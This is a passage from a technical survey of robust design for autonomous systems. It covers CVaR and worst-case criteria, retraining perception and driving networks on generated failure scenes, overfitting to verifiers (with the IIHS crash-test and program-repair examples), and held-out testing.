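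Derivatives at the expected conditions can mislead if the slope changes a lot as conditions vary. For the braking car, the slope at μ = 0.9 is a fifth of the slope at μ = 0.4. A planner can instead include several conditions explicitly. *SURE* (2026) plans how a robot arm should catch a falling egg when the time of contact is uncertain. The plan has ten branches for different contact times that all rejoin a common path. In the cases tested, the impact speed stayed below 2.67 m/s, while an ordinary plan reached 3.93 m/s. In physical trials with two timing settings, the robot caught the egg in 85% of attempts with the branching plan and 45% with the ordinary one.

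### How much of the tail to guard against

Reducing variance is one of several ways to make a design more cautious. A designer can also limit the probability of failure (a *chance constraint*) or guard against the worst permitted case. *Conditional value-at-risk* (CVaR), the average loss over the worst few per cent of cases, lies between these two.

The braking car shows how they differ. Suppose friction and delay are independent, with all values in their ranges equally likely. The table gives the shortest braking point θ that meets each condition.

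| Condition | θ | Cases that fail | Average distance to spare |
|---|---|---|---|
| The average margin is zero | 41.1 m | 44% | 0 m |
| At most 5% of cases fail | 56.2 m | 5% | 15.1 m |
| The average margin in the worst 5% is zero | 58.4 m | 2.2% | 17.3 m |
| No case fails | 63.0 m | 0% | 21.9 m |

The last column shows how much farther from the obstacle the car stops in ordinary driving than it needs to. Reducing the failure rate from 5% to zero adds about 7 m on average.

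The table omits variance because it is the same for every θ. A variance penalty would only help if the designer could also change something like the speed. Halving the speed would reduce the standard deviation of the stopping distance from 8.2 to 2.3 m but make the journey slower. Variance is a natural measure where any fluctuation is unwelcome. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025) gives the example of passenger comfort, where a driving system has to limit variation in acceleration while a separate constraint covers collisions.

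A chance constraint limits how often the car fails but not how badly. With θ at 56.2 m, a shortfall of 10 cm and one of 6 m count the same. Such constraints can also make optimization hard. *Risk Aware Safe Control with Multi-Modal Sensing for Dynamic Obstacle Avoidance* (2025) concerns vehicles near pedestrians and other vulnerable road users. It describes its constraint as non-convex and intractable, and replaces it with a convex approximation based on CVaR. Chance constraints are easier to handle in special cases, such as when the uncertainty about an obstacle's position is Gaussian. The constraint then becomes a larger safety distance, as *Distributed Stochastic Optimal Control for Pattern-Oriented Swarms* (2026) explains for groups of robots.

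CVaR takes severity into account and also limits the failure rate. If the average margin in the worst 5% of cases is at least zero, at most 5% of cases can fail, a property that *Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Bandit-Based Adaptation for Quadrupedal Locomotion* (2025) states for walking robots. In the table, the actual rate is less than half of that. (Papers differ in notation, and the same 5% tail can appear as α = 0.05 or α = 0.95.)

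The disadvantage is that most simulations contribute nothing to the estimate. Out of 512 runs, only the worst 26 count towards a 5% CVaR, whereas all 512 count towards the variance. Averaging over the worst 5% can also hide a very rare disaster. If one case in 1,000 has a cost of 10 and the rest have a cost of 0, the 5% CVaR is only 0.2.

Worst-case design, the aim of the min-max searches in the third section, protects against every permitted disturbance, but the least likely one can determine the whole design. If the worst case comes from a random sample, it also depends on which disturbances happen to be drawn. *RCSP* (2026), a planner for robots that move among obstacles, uses CVaR for this reason. According to its appendix, one extreme or noisy simulation can dominate a worst-case score, while an average can hide danger. CVaR averages a chosen fraction of the worst outcomes, so it equals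 the overall average when that fraction includes every sample and the worst case when it includes only one.

Many of these systems use CVaR to choose the robot's next command while it is moving. The size of the tail, set by the risk level, is then a design parameter. *DiffCVaR* (2026) notes that controllers with fixed risk levels can become too conservative in dense, fast-changing surroundings. *Safe Navigation in Uncertain Crowded Environments Using Risk Adaptive CVaR Barrier Functions* (2025) adjusts the risk level as the robot moves through a crowd, and picks the safe command closest to the one the robot would otherwise have used. *DiffCVaR* sets the level with reinforcement learning, because hand-written rules are difficult to tune when several obstacles may each behave in different ways.

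## Retraining learned components on the failures found

Ghosh and colleagues, discussed in the third section, left a car's camera software unchanged and looked for a controller that could tolerate its errors. Engineers can also correct the errors by retraining the neural network that makes them. The design parameters θ are then the network's weights, of which there may be many thousands or more. RADIUM repairs such a network by following gradients through a differentiable simulator. Without one, engineers can turn each counterexample into training data and retrain the network.

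Training lowers the average error over all the data, so the network can still fail the added cases, as Dawson and Fan's planner did. Ten counterexamples among 10,000 older images carry only 0.1% of the weight in that average. If the engineer copies each one 1,000 times, they carry half the weight, and the network may get worse at everything else. The engineer has to balance new and old data, and also needs to know the correct output for each new case.

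### Images that a detector gets wrong

Dreossi, Ghosh and colleagues (2018), in *Counterexample-Guided Data Augmentation*, applied this idea to networks that find cars in road images. Their program generates artificial images, adds those the network gets wrong to the training set and retrains the network. Conventional augmentation rotates, crops or recolours existing images regardless of what the network has already learned.

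The image generator places one to three cars on one of 35 road backgrounds and adjusts the brightness, contrast, sharpness and colour. Because the generator sets the cars' positions, nobody has to label the images by hand. An image counts as a counterexample if the network detects less than 75% of the cars, or if less than 75% of its detections are real cars. Since an image has at most three cars, missing even one makes it a counterexample, but a single false detection doesn't if the network also detects three real cars.

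The program records the properties of each counterexample in an *error table*, where engineers can look for patterns, such as missed white cars on forest roads. For numerical properties, Dreossi and colleagues look for the direction in which the counterexamples vary most. If the counterexamples occur at every level of brightness, brightness probably has little to do with the failures. A property that hardly varies among them is a more likely cause.

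Engineers can also use the table to choose what to add to the training set. *VERIFAI* (2019), which describes a toolkit for testing systems with learned components, compares three options: a random selection from the table, a group of similar counterexamples, and new images generated from the pattern of variation.

Dreossi and colleagues found that counterexamples improved the detector more than conventional augmentation did. But they trained and tested the detector on images from the same generator, so the experiment does not show how well the improvement carries over to real roads.

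### An aircraft that follows the centreline

A perception error matters most when it makes the whole system fail. In *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System*, Fremont, Chiu and colleagues (2020) used the VerifAI toolkit to test and retrain TaxiNet, an experimental Boeing system that steers an aircraft along a runway. A neural network uses images from a camera on the right wing to estimate the aircraft's heading error and distance from the centreline. A hand-written controller uses these estimates to steer.

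Boeing required the aircraft to stay within 1.5 m of the centreline. The researchers wanted to start some runs up to 8 m away, so they relaxed the requirement. The aircraft had to come within 1.5 m in the first ten seconds and stay there for the rest of a 30-second run.

They varied six quantities in a flight simulator:

- the aircraft's starting position along and across the runway, and its heading, which could be up to 30° off
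- the time of day, from 6 am to 6 pm
- the type of cloud, with six options
- the amount of rain.

The aircraft met the requirement in 55.2% of more than 4,000 random runs and left the runway in 9.1%. The Berkeley researchers did not know which images Boeing had used for training, so they worked out the causes from the results. They plotted the margin against each condition and found three main problems.

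The aircraft consistently failed to follow the centreline in the dim light of early morning. It also veered off the runway between about 1,350 and 1,500 m, where another runway crosses and hides the painted markings. Its performance was also erratic on clear afternoons, which was harder to explain because the runway was bright and easy to see. The researchers noticed that the aircraft's own shadow moved across the image at those times. When they switched off shadows in the simulator, the erratic behaviour disappeared.

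Before retraining the network, the researchers checked that it was the faulty part. They replayed the failures but gave the controller the true position and heading instead of the network's estimates. The aircraft then met the requirement every time, so the controller did not need to be changed.

They trained three new networks, each with as many images as the original. The simulator supplied the correct position and heading for every image.

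| Training images | Runs that met the requirement | Runs that left the runway |
|---|---|---|
| Original set | 55% | 9.1% |
| Random conditions | 82% | 3.9% |
| Evenly spread conditions | 83% | 0.6% |
| More images from the intersection and the start of the runway | 86% | 0.5% |

Most of the improvement came from replacing the original images with a more varied set that was not aimed at any known failure. This removed the problems with time of day and cloud, but not the one at the intersection. For the last network, the researchers took half of the images from the stretch between 1,200 and 1,600 m, up from a fifth. The aircraft then rarely left the runway at the intersection, though it still typically strayed several metres from the centreline. On the rest of the runway, it did worse than with the other two new networks.

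The researchers also tried a method closer to that of Dreossi and colleagues. They took the network that had reached 82%, added a fifth more images to its training data and continued training it. Additional random images raised the figure to 85%. Images from a distribution that VerifAI had learned by searching for failures left it at 82%, and images from the intersection alone lowered it to 73%.

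The share of intersection images does not explain this drop. According to the sampling ranges in the paper, the 200 m around the intersection supplied about a quarter of the images in both this experiment and the one that reached 86%. But the researchers trained the 86% network on the whole mixture from the beginning and validated it on ordinary images. In the experiment that ended at 73%, they added the extra images later and also included them in the validation set. Either difference could have contributed to the drop.

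Fremont and colleagues ran only one round of the loop. They point out that a 14% failure rate is far too high for a safety-critical system, although TaxiNet is a prototype that Boeing did not intend to deploy.

### Changing recorded traffic until the car crashes

TaxiNet's network estimates a position, and the simulator can supply the correct one for retraining. If a network instead outputs steering and braking commands directly, someone has to decide what the right command would have been at each moment before a crash. Reinforcement learning avoids this problem by having the network, called a *policy*, drive through the scene while the training program rewards progress and penalizes collisions.

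Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *CAT*, built a loop of this kind around 500 recorded traffic scenes from Waymo, a driverless car company. CAT stands for closed-loop adversarial training. Each round has four steps:

1. Choose a recorded scene and keep its first second.
2. Use a motion prediction network to propose possible paths for one other vehicle, with a probability for each.
3. Compare these paths with those that the policy has recently driven in the same scene, and select the path with the highest combined score for probability and collision.
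4. Replay the scene with the other vehicle on this path, and train the policy on what happens.

Suppose path A has a probability of 30% and would hit the car in one of the car's last five drives, while path B has a probability of 5% and would hit it in all five. If the five drives are equally likely, the scores are 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06 and 0.05 × 1 = 0.05, so CAT chooses path A. The actual formula also gives less weight to later collisions, because predictions become less certain with time. Like the prior p₀(φ) in RADIUM, the predicted probability favours paths that a real driver might take.

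Comparing two lists of paths is fast. Zhang and colleagues note that an earlier method took several minutes to create each dangerous scene, which is too slow for training on millions of drives.

In *From Attacks to Curricula*, Mei, Nie and colleagues (2026) used CAT as a baseline for their own method. They trained policies on 382 Waymo scenes and tested them on 98 others. A policy trained only on recorded traffic crashed in 18.7% of the test scenes, and in 40.3% when another vehicle behaved aggressively. Training with CAT lowered these rates to 16.0% and 35.8%.

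In CAT, the other vehicle follows its chosen path however the policy responds. Once the policy learns to slow down, that vehicle may pass in front without conflict, so an old crash scene can become harmless. CAT deals with this by generating new paths from the policy's recent drives. Rong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Scenario Orchestration for Closed-loop Policy Evaluation of Autonomous Driving*, measured a similar effect in tests that use scripted traffic. With two simulated drivers, one assertive and one cautious, the scripted tests produced the intended conflict on average in only one of three attempts for a cut-in, a left turn and a vehicle running a red light. A program that kept adjusting the other vehicles' speeds and routes produced it every time. They used this program for testing, but it would also suit a training loop that reuses old scenes.

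### Keeping the other vehicles realistic

A search that rewards collisions can produce traffic that no driver would meet. CAT's motion predictor makes this less likely, but it does not check whether vehicles obey traffic rules.

The program in *KG-ASG* (Wang, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) assigns one vehicle to cause the collision and up to two others to limit the tested car's room to escape without hitting it. It checks each scene and rejects any that breaks traffic rules, requires physically impossible motion or involves a second collision. When the tested car simply repeated its recorded path, 92.6% of attacks succeeded, and 92.4% succeeded under the rule and physics constraints. The constraints therefore barely reduced attack success, although a car that cannot react is an easy target. The program generates scenes for testing, so these figures do not show whether realistic attackers produce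 better drivers.

### Crashes that no driver could avoid

A realistic vehicle can still cause an unavoidable crash, for example by swerving into the car from the next lane. If every action ends in the same collision, the penalty gives the policy no information about which action is better.

Mei and colleagues generate scenes that a driver can survive. They test each proposed path with a rule-based driver that is given the exact future paths of the other vehicles, and they count the scene as survivable if this driver avoids a collision and completes at least 85% of the route. They then retrain CAT's motion predictor with *direct preference optimization*, which trains it on pairs of paths to make the preferred one more likely. In most pairs, the preferred path is survivable and the other is not. If no path in a scene is survivable, the preferred path is the one that lets the rule-based driver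 get further.

The retrained predictor proposed 20 unsurvivable paths, compared with 606 before. These counts match a total of 15,360 paths, or 32 for each of the 480 scenes, so the share fell from 3.9% to 0.1%. Unsurvivable paths were rare even before retraining, but they were probably more common among the scenes CAT used for training, because it selects paths partly for their likelihood of causing a collision. The remaining scenes were about as dangerous as before, with the shortest time to collision averaging 0.58 seconds for both predictors.

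The rule-based driver is an imperfect test of whether a scene is survivable. It has access to future events, so it may survive a scene in which a real car would detect the danger too late. It also responds only by braking or accelerating while it follows its lane. A scene that a driver could survive by swerving may therefore count as unsurvivable, and the policy would then get less practice at swerving.

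### Choosing which scenes to train on

Mei and colleagues also changed how often each scene appears in training. A separate network predicts the current policy's chance of success in each scene, and the program chooses scenes in proportion to their predicted chance of failure. A scene with a 90% predicted chance of failure appears nine times as often as one with a 10% chance. Without the survivability check, the program would keep choosing impossible scenes, because the policy never gets better at them.

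The network bases its prediction on the policy's actions in 149 standard situations and on information from earlier drives through the scene. It was right in 73% of all cases, and in 88.5% of the tenth in which it was most confident of failure. The program updates the predictions every 25,000 training steps. It can also create a new dangerous scene at the start of each drive, and the chance of this rises from zero to 90% over the first half of training. The policy therefore begins with mostly ordinary traffic, but the program always favours the hard scenes among those available.

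The table gives the results on the 98 test scenes. Route completion is the average share of the planned route that the car covered.

| Training scenes | Crashes, recorded traffic | Route completion, recorded traffic | Crashes, aggressive traffic | Route completion, aggressive traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded traffic only | 18.7% | 73.7% | 40.3% | 65.8% |
| CAT | 16.0% | 75.7% | 35.8% | 67.7% |
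| Survivable, chosen at random | 14.8% | 77.8% | 33.3% | 70.1% |
| Survivable, chosen by predicted failure | 11.8% | 79.3% | 31.4% | 71.7% |

The survivability check alone lowered the crash rate in recorded traffic by 1.2 percentage points, which is modest evidence because the standard deviation between training runs was 2.6 points. The full method has a clearer advantage in recorded traffic, and it brought the crash rate below 16% after about 564,000 training steps, compared with 950,000 for CAT. Even so, the best policy crashed in about one in nine scenes of ordinary recorded traffic.

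### Policies that become too cautious

Training on dangerous scenes can also teach a policy to avoid driving. Suppose that driving through a junction earns 60 points, waiting earns 10 and a crash deducts 100. Driving is the better choice if the chance of a crash is below 50%. In ordinary traffic, the chance might be 2%. But if 60% of the training scenes contain a vehicle that hits anyone who enters the junction, the chance in training is about 61%. A policy that cannot tell these scenes from ordinary ones will learn to wait every time.

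The survivability check of Mei and colleagues also helps limit excessive caution. The rule-based driver has to complete 85% of the route, so a scene does not count as survivable if the only safe response is to stop. Route completion rose by about two percentage points in both kinds of traffic when they added the check. However, CAT without the check had also raised route completion compared with training on recorded traffic, so the unfiltered scenes did not make the policy more cautious overall in this experiment.

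The way the program chooses scenes can have a larger effect. When Mei and colleagues chose scenes by a fixed measure of complexity and risk, the policy crashed about as often in recorded traffic as with random choice (14.7% compared with 14.8%), but it completed only 74.5% of the route instead of 77.8%. Crash rates alone would not have shown this difference. Average speed is another useful check, and *Self-Aware Active Learning Enables Continual Improvement in Autonomous Driving* (2026) includes it alongside the collision rate in a similar training loop with 400 training scenes and 100 test scenes.

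### Diagnosing a weakness before generating cases

Two crashes can look the same in the results but have different causes. One policy may detect another vehicle too late, while a second policy detects it in time but delays its response. Do, Cao and colleagues (2026) argue in *SPHINX* that a scene generator should have information about the cause before it creates new training scenes.

Their program checks each moment of a drive for signs of trouble. It estimates which parts of the image influenced the policy and whether they were relevant to driving. It also measures how uncertain the policy was about its commands and how abruptly the commands changed. A model that can interpret images then reviews the most suspicious moments, labels the behaviour as reasonable, hesitant or unreasonable, and describes the likely cause. A language model uses this description to plan a new scene.

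The program runs each scene in a simulator to check that it obeys physics and traffic rules and still triggers the diagnosed weakness. It repairs or rejects any scene that fails a check. Engineers then retrain the policy on the accepted scenes and the original data.

In one example, a vehicle turned across the car's path from the right. The original policy kept the throttle almost fully open, hardly braked and steered sharply at the last moment. After retraining, the policy released the throttle early, braked with increasing force and steered away smoothly.

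Do and colleagues compared the program with two others that use language models to create dangerous scenes, ChatScene and LLM-Attacker. The table shows the share of test scenes that each driving network completed without an infraction, averaged over five types of scene. (The description of the experiment lists a network called MILE, but the results are for TCP.)

| Driving network | Before retraining | After ChatScene | After LLM-Attacker | After SPHINX |
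|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAVE-2 | 22% | 42% | 58% | 86% |
| TransFuser | 31% | 50% | 65% | 88% |
| TCP | 37% | 54% | 70% | 93% |
| RAP-ResNet | 31% | 53% | 68% | 92% |

The differences are large and consistent across networks, but the test may favour SPHINX. Do and colleagues built the test set from scenes made by all three generators, so some test scenes came from the program that produced SPHINX's training scenes. Separate results for each generator's scenes would show how much this matters.

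The comparison also does not isolate the effect of the diagnosis, because SPHINX's checks and its way of building scenes differ from those of the other programs too. Running SPHINX without the diagnosis would test the central idea better. The traffic-rule check is hard to reconcile with the test set, because it requires other vehicles to travel in the correct direction, yet one of the five types of test scene involves a wrong-way driver.

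### Forgetting how to drive normally

All the test scenes for SPHINX were dangerous, so the results do not show whether the retrained networks still drive well in ordinary traffic. Neural networks can lose an old skill when they train on new data, a problem known as *catastrophic forgetting*. The drop from 82% to 73% in the taxiing study may be an example. *Lamarck's Driving School* (2026) raises the related concern that adversarial training may bias a policy towards worst cases without showing which sequence of training scenes leads to lasting improvements.

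The usual remedy is to keep ordinary cases in the training data. *VILTA* (2026) alternates between challenging and normal scenes. In normal traffic, its policy performed about as well as the leading methods it was compared with. This suggests the policy kept its ordinary driving skills, but it does not show how much it would have lost without the alternation.

Mei and colleagues keep every recorded scene in their library. When a scene has more than five generated versions, they discard the oldest ones. Their policy crashed less often in recorded traffic than a policy trained only on recorded traffic, so training on dangerous scenes did not harm ordinary driving on average. That training could still have made the policy worse in individual scenes that it used to handle well.

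The effect of the same kind of retraining can also vary between networks. *CriticalScenes* (2026) retrained two driving networks on generated scenes and tested them on NeuroNCAP, a separate collection of dangerous situations. SparseDrive's collision rate was originally 52.7%. It rose to 57.0% when the researchers prepared the network for retraining by increasing the number of paths it could choose from, then fell to 28.2% after retraining. UniAD's rate barely changed, from 66.7% to 65.2%. It hit stationary objects less often but had slightly more frontal and side collisions, even though it had become much better at predicting the reference paths.

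## How a design comes to fit only the failures that were found

The collision rates for SparseDrive and UniAD came from scenes that neither network had trained on. Tests on the retraining scenes alone could not have shown how well either network handled new ones. When a design passes the cases its verifier finds but still fails in others that occur in use, it has *overfitted to the verifier*. One way to measure this is the *gap*:

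gap = (failure rate on fresh random cases) − (failure rate on the cases used for repair).

The fresh cases come from the distribution of disturbances expected in use.

### The gap for the braking car

Suppose again that friction μ (0.4 to 0.9) and brake delay t (0.2 to 0.6 s) are independent, with all values equally likely. For a given delay, the car fails if the friction is below 20.4/(θ − 20t). Averaging over all delays gives, for θ between about 35 and 55 m,

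failure rate = 2 × [2.548 × ln((θ − 4)/(θ − 12)) − 0.4].

In the first section, the designer started at 35 m, moved to 42 m after one failure and could move to 63 m after another.

| θ | Failures in the cases used for repair | Failures in fresh random cases | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35 m | No repair yet | 72% | – |
| 42 m | 0 of 1 | 40% | 40 points |
| 63 m | 0 of 2 | 0% | 0 points |

The gap doesn't show whether a repair helped. At 42 m, the car has a large gap but fails much less often than it did at 35 m, while a design that fails in 70% of both sets of cases has no gap. The gap also doesn't reveal faults in the simulator, because the fresh cases run in the same simulator.

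### What opens the gap

A design with many parameters can fit a few cases one by one. Suppose the car could measure friction and delay, and looked up its braking point in a table with 100 entries, one for each combination of ten friction bands and ten delay bands. All the entries start at 35 m. If the falsifier finds failures in ten different entries and the designer corrects those ten, the car passes every known case. But each entry covers only 1% of cases, so at least 62% of new cases still fail.

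With a single θ, a repair for one condition helps in all the others. If the ten failures were a random sample of the failures at 35 m, the designer could set θ to the longest distance any of them needs. Another failure from the same population would have a 1 in 11 chance of needing a longer distance, so the failure rate would drop from 72% to 6.6% on average.

Finding more failures helps little if they are all of one type. For example, the falsifier might return hundreds of failures, all from roads with a friction of at least 0.7. Braking at 41.1 m would prevent all of them, but a car that does this still fails in 44% of fresh cases.

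A revised design can also pass the old failure cases without being safer. Suppose a car needs one second to cross a junction, and another vehicle arrives at a random moment within a ten-second period. The car always enters after two seconds, so every crash found in testing involves a vehicle that arrived between two and three seconds. If the designer makes the car enter after five seconds instead, it passes all the old cases but still crashes in 10% of new ones.

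Two designs can fail equally often but in different ways. In *Evaluation as Evolution* (2026), two driving policies each failed in 51.4% of attacks, but their types of collision differed significantly. Failures collected from one policy may therefore be poor training material for the other, or for a much-revised version of the same policy.

Finally, a repair can move failures to cases the search does not cover. The risk is greater if the designer uses the same search to repair and judge the design. Suppose a detector rounds every pixel in its camera image to one of a few brightness levels. A tiny change to the image then usually has no effect on the output, so a gradient search has no slope to follow and finds nothing, even though the images that fool the detector still exist.

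Many published defences for image classifiers relied on unusable gradients of this kind and failed against stronger attacks, as Rice, Wong and Kolter recount in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* (2020). In Dawson and Fan's 2023 comparison, some designs similarly appeared robust because they handled every failure their own search predicted, but they did not handle all of the 100,000 random cases.

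### Cars strengthened on the side that was tested

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American organisation that rates cars, introduced a crash test in 2012 in which only a quarter of the car's width, always on the driver's side, hits a barrier at 40 mph (64 km/h). Manufacturers responded by changing the structure of 97 vehicles, and nearly three-quarters of these then earned a good rating.

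For IIHS's *Small overlap gap* (2016), engineers crash-tested the passenger's side of seven small SUVs that had good ratings. Only one would have earned a good rating on that side. Three would have been acceptable, two marginal and one poor. The worst was the Toyota RAV4, whose door opened and whose structure moved up to 13 inches (33 cm) further into the cabin than in the driver's-side test.

With the bumper covers off, the RAV4 and the Nissan Rogue looked different on the two sides. Two other models looked symmetrical, but the crash also pushed substantially more of their structure into the cabin on the passenger's side, possibly because their manufacturers used thicker or stronger material only on the driver's side.

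Some of the differences had other causes. The Buick Encore's structure performed almost identically on both sides, but the car lost its good rating because the dummy's head slid between two airbags. Steering and pedal supports may also strengthen the driver's side of any car.

In an older test, the barrier hits 40% of the car's width, and some countries where people drive on the left run the test on the opposite side of the car. When IIHS ran this test on the passenger's side of the RAV4 and the Honda CR-V, both would have earned good ratings, with little difference from the driver's side. The RAV4's two sides therefore performed very differently only in the test that manufacturers expected on one side. This is strong evidence that the choice of test shaped the design, although it comes from very few cars.

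The driver's-side repairs were still worth making. According to IIHS's *Small overlap front crash rating program delivers real-world benefits*, drivers of vehicles rated good are 12% less likely to die in a frontal crash than drivers of vehicles rated poor. IIHS had encouraged manufacturers to start with the driver's side if this let them improve more vehicles quickly.

IIHS added a passenger's-side test in 2017. The following year, it began requiring at least an acceptable result in that test for its highest award (Cars.com, *10 Cars Pass IIHS' New Passenger-Side Crash Test*). In a later round, five of seven small SUVs earned good ratings (Safe Home Alabama, *Good Ratings for Five Small SUVs in Passenger-Side Small Overlap Crash Test*).

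### Programs that pass only the tests used to repair them

Larger samples are available for software. *Is the Cure Worse Than the Disease?* (Smith, Barr and colleagues, 2015) studied two tools that repair faulty programs by deleting lines of code or copying them from elsewhere in the same program. The programs were homework from an introductory course, and the instructor's solutions were only 13 to 24 lines long.

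Each assignment had two independent sets of tests. The instructor wrote the first set from the assignment's requirements, and a program generated most of the second set to exercise every branch of the correct solution. The two repair tools used only the instructor's tests, and each made more than 62,000 attempts. One tool produced a repair that passed all of the instructor's tests in 26% of its attempts, and the other did so in 31%. The median repair from each tool passed only 75% of the second set.

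This 25-point difference resembles the gap, but it is a share of tests rather than a failure rate in use. The results also depended on the tests and the original program:

- When the tools had only a quarter, half or three-quarters of the instructor's tests, their repairs passed fewer of the others.
- When a program had already passed most tests, one of the tools often left it worse than before.
- Repairs based on the generated tests did much worse on the instructor's tests than the reverse, even though the generated tests exercised every branch of the correct solution.

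Students who repaired their own programs overfitted to the instructor's tests about as much as automatic repair tools did.

Automatically generating more tests does not necessarily solve the problem. *Test Case Generation for Program Repair* (2017) reports an experiment on 224 faults in Java programs. The extra tests changed some repairs but were not effective at turning incorrect repairs into correct ones.

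### Neural networks that learn one attack

Rice and colleagues found that overfitting in image classifiers can grow during training. They trained networks on images that an attack had altered to cause mistakes, changing each pixel by at most 3% of the brightness range. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, the network at its best point in training misclassified 43.2% of attacked test images. By the end of training, it misclassified 51.4%, although it had kept improving on its training images. On ImageNet, a larger set, the error rate rose from 62.7% to 85.5%.

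These tests used new images but the same type of attack. In *Robust Reinforcement Learning using Adversarial Populations*, Vinitsky, Du and colleagues (2020) changed the attacker instead. They trained simulated robots to move while an *adversary*, a second neural network, disturbed their motor commands. The adversary's reward was the negative of the robot's, so it learned to lower the robot's reward.

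The researchers repeated the training from different random starting points, then tested the robots against adversaries from other runs. A robot did well against the adversary it had trained with but very badly against the others, although all the adversaries were subject to the same limits. For example, if an adversary always pushes from the north in a given situation, the robot learns to lean north and may fall when the push comes from the south.

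Robots trained against three adversaries that took turns at random also coped with adversaries from other training runs. The three might have been weaker opponents, so Vinitsky and colleagues also tested the robots with changed friction on different parts of their bodies. The table shows the average reward in those tests, where higher is better.

| Simulated robot | No adversary | One adversary | Three adversaries | Five adversaries |
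|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 472 | 913 | 1,598 | 1,565 |
| Half-Cheetah | 5,592 | 5,664 | 6,046 | 6,406 |
| Ant | 2,908 | 3,206 | 3,272 | 3,203 |

Adding adversaries helped a lot on Hopper and somewhat on Half-Cheetah, but made almost no difference on Ant. On Hopper, results improved with up to three adversaries and then tended to decline. Total training was fixed, so each additional adversary left less training for the others.

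### Driving policies tested against other attackers

Two recent papers make similar comparisons for driving policies. Both use the same simulator and recorded Waymo scenes, and both include CAT, the training method from the previous section. *Steerable Adversarial Scenario Generation through Test-Time Preference Alignment* (2025) compares CAT with a rule-based attacker, and *Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving* (2026) compares it with a heuristic attacker. The table shows how often the policies crashed.

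| Training | CAT attacks, 2025 | Rule-based attacks, 2025 | CAT attacks, 2026 | Heuristic attacks, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded traffic only | 45.4% | 46.1% | 36.8% | 31.0% |
| CAT | 29.8% | 38.9% | 31.3% | 26.1% |
| Rule-based or heuristic attacks | 34.8% | 29.3% | 31.1% | 27.9% |

In the 2025 results, each policy did best against the attacker it had trained with. The policy trained only on recorded traffic crashed about equally often in both tests, so neither attacker was much harder in general. Training with CAT lowered the crash rate by 15.6 points against CAT but by only 7.2 points against the rule-based attacker. Training with the rule-based attacker lowered it by 16.8 points against that attacker and by 10.6 points against CAT. About half of the improvement carried over to the other attacker, though a standard deviation of three to five points makes this a rough estimate.

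The 2026 results, averaged over six learning algorithms, show no such advantage. Policies trained with CAT did better against the heuristic attacker than policies trained against that attacker. According to the paper, the older methods often do well against their own attacks and worse against others, but these averages do not support that. The difference between the two papers' results suggests that the advantage depends on details such as the learning algorithm.

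The 2026 paper also tests policies on rare and dangerous events from the original recordings. When other vehicles could react, the shortest time to collision averaged 0.59 seconds for policies trained on recorded traffic, 0.83 seconds for those trained with CAT, and 0.99 seconds for those trained with ADV-0, the paper's own method. So training on generated failures also improved safety in recorded events, at least in simulation.

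ADV-0 deals with outdated cases by retraining the attacker as the policy changes. It uses the policy's recent drives to estimate how well the policy would do against each possible attack, and trains the attacker to favor those that would lower the policy's reward most. Across the five test sets, policies trained this way crashed in 24.0% of scenes on average, compared with 25.8% when the attacker stayed fixed. The difference is smaller than the typical variation between training runs, but the crash rate was lower with retraining in every test set.

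### Worse in ordinary conditions

Training on extreme cases can also make a design worse in ordinary ones. The 2025 paper tested its policies in recorded traffic without an attacker.

| Training | Crashes | Route completion | Average speed, relative to the first row |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded traffic only | 23% | 72% | 100% |
| CAT | 18% | 67% | 80% |
| Rule-based attacks | 13% | 63% | 66% |
| SAGE, the paper's own method | 16% | 77% | 103% |

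The policy trained on rule-based attacks crashed least, but it drove a third more slowly and completed less of its route. The gap, the crash rate in ordinary scenes minus the crash rate in the attacks, would not reveal this problem. The policy crashed in 13% of ordinary scenes and 29.3% of rule-based attacks, so its gap is about −16 points. A negative gap is common when the cases used for repair are much harder than ordinary ones, and it doesn't rule out overfitting to those cases.

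Training against attacks doesn't always reduce route completion. SAGE starts with mild attacks and gradually makes them more aggressive and more frequent, and its policy completed more of the route than any other. Even with CAT, route completion rose by about three points in the 2026 paper.

Random cases can have the same effect if too many of them are extreme. Vinitsky and colleagues used domain randomization to train Half-Cheetah on surfaces with between 10% and 90% of normal friction, and also varied its mass. It became much better on the most slippery surfaces, but its average reward in tests over the same range was 3,864, compared with 5,659 for a robot trained without any variation. When they changed the friction range to between 50% and 150%, domain randomization produced the most robust robot.

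### When the gap stays small

If a verifier proves a design safe for every disturbance in the stated set, both failure rates are zero within that set, so there is no gap between them. This is true however few counterexamples the designer used.

Without a proof, having few parameters still helps a design handle new cases, provided the cases used to set them are a random sample. Suppose the designer of the braking car draws N random cases and sets θ to the longest distance that any of them needs. A new random case is equally likely to take any place in the ranking of all N + 1 cases, so the chance that it needs the longest distance is 1/(N + 1). With 99 cases, the expected failure rate is 1%.

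A similar rule applies to d parameters if the problem is convex, has a single best design and has at least one design that passes every case. Suppose the designer optimizes for N + 1 random cases. At most d of them determine the best design, and leaving out any other case would not change it. The design would therefore pass that case even without having used it. Since the new case is equally likely to be any of the N + 1, its chance of failure is at most

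d/(N + 1).

For six parameters and 599 cases, this limit is 1%. The camera-guided cars in the RADIUM experiments had 64,000 parameters, so they would need about 6.4 million cases for the same limit. However, the rule does not apply to the cars' neural networks, because training them is not a convex problem. It also does not apply to cases that a falsifier has chosen, because those are not a random sample.

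For such systems, the variety of the cases matters more. ADV-0 chooses each attack with a probability proportional to

e^(−R/τ),

where R is the policy's estimated reward under that attack and τ controls the variety. When τ is close to zero, the program almost always picks the most harmful attack. The policy then learned less, probably because the attacks overwhelmed it early in training. With τ = 5, the choice depended so little on harm that the method behaved like domain randomization and often missed the policy's weaknesses. The best results came from τ = 0.1, which favours harmful attacks but still includes others.

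## Testing a revised design without bias

Repairing a design against varied cases makes overfitting less likely, but it doesn't show whether a particular design has overfitted. To find out, a tester needs a *held-out test*, with cases and results that the designer hasn't used in any revision. In the simplest kind, the designer freezes θ after the last revision, and the tester then draws random cases from the distribution expected in use and counts the failures.

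### What a clean test shows

Suppose a design fails with probability p in each case. The chance that it passes n independent cases in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit on the failure rate is the p at which this chance is 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

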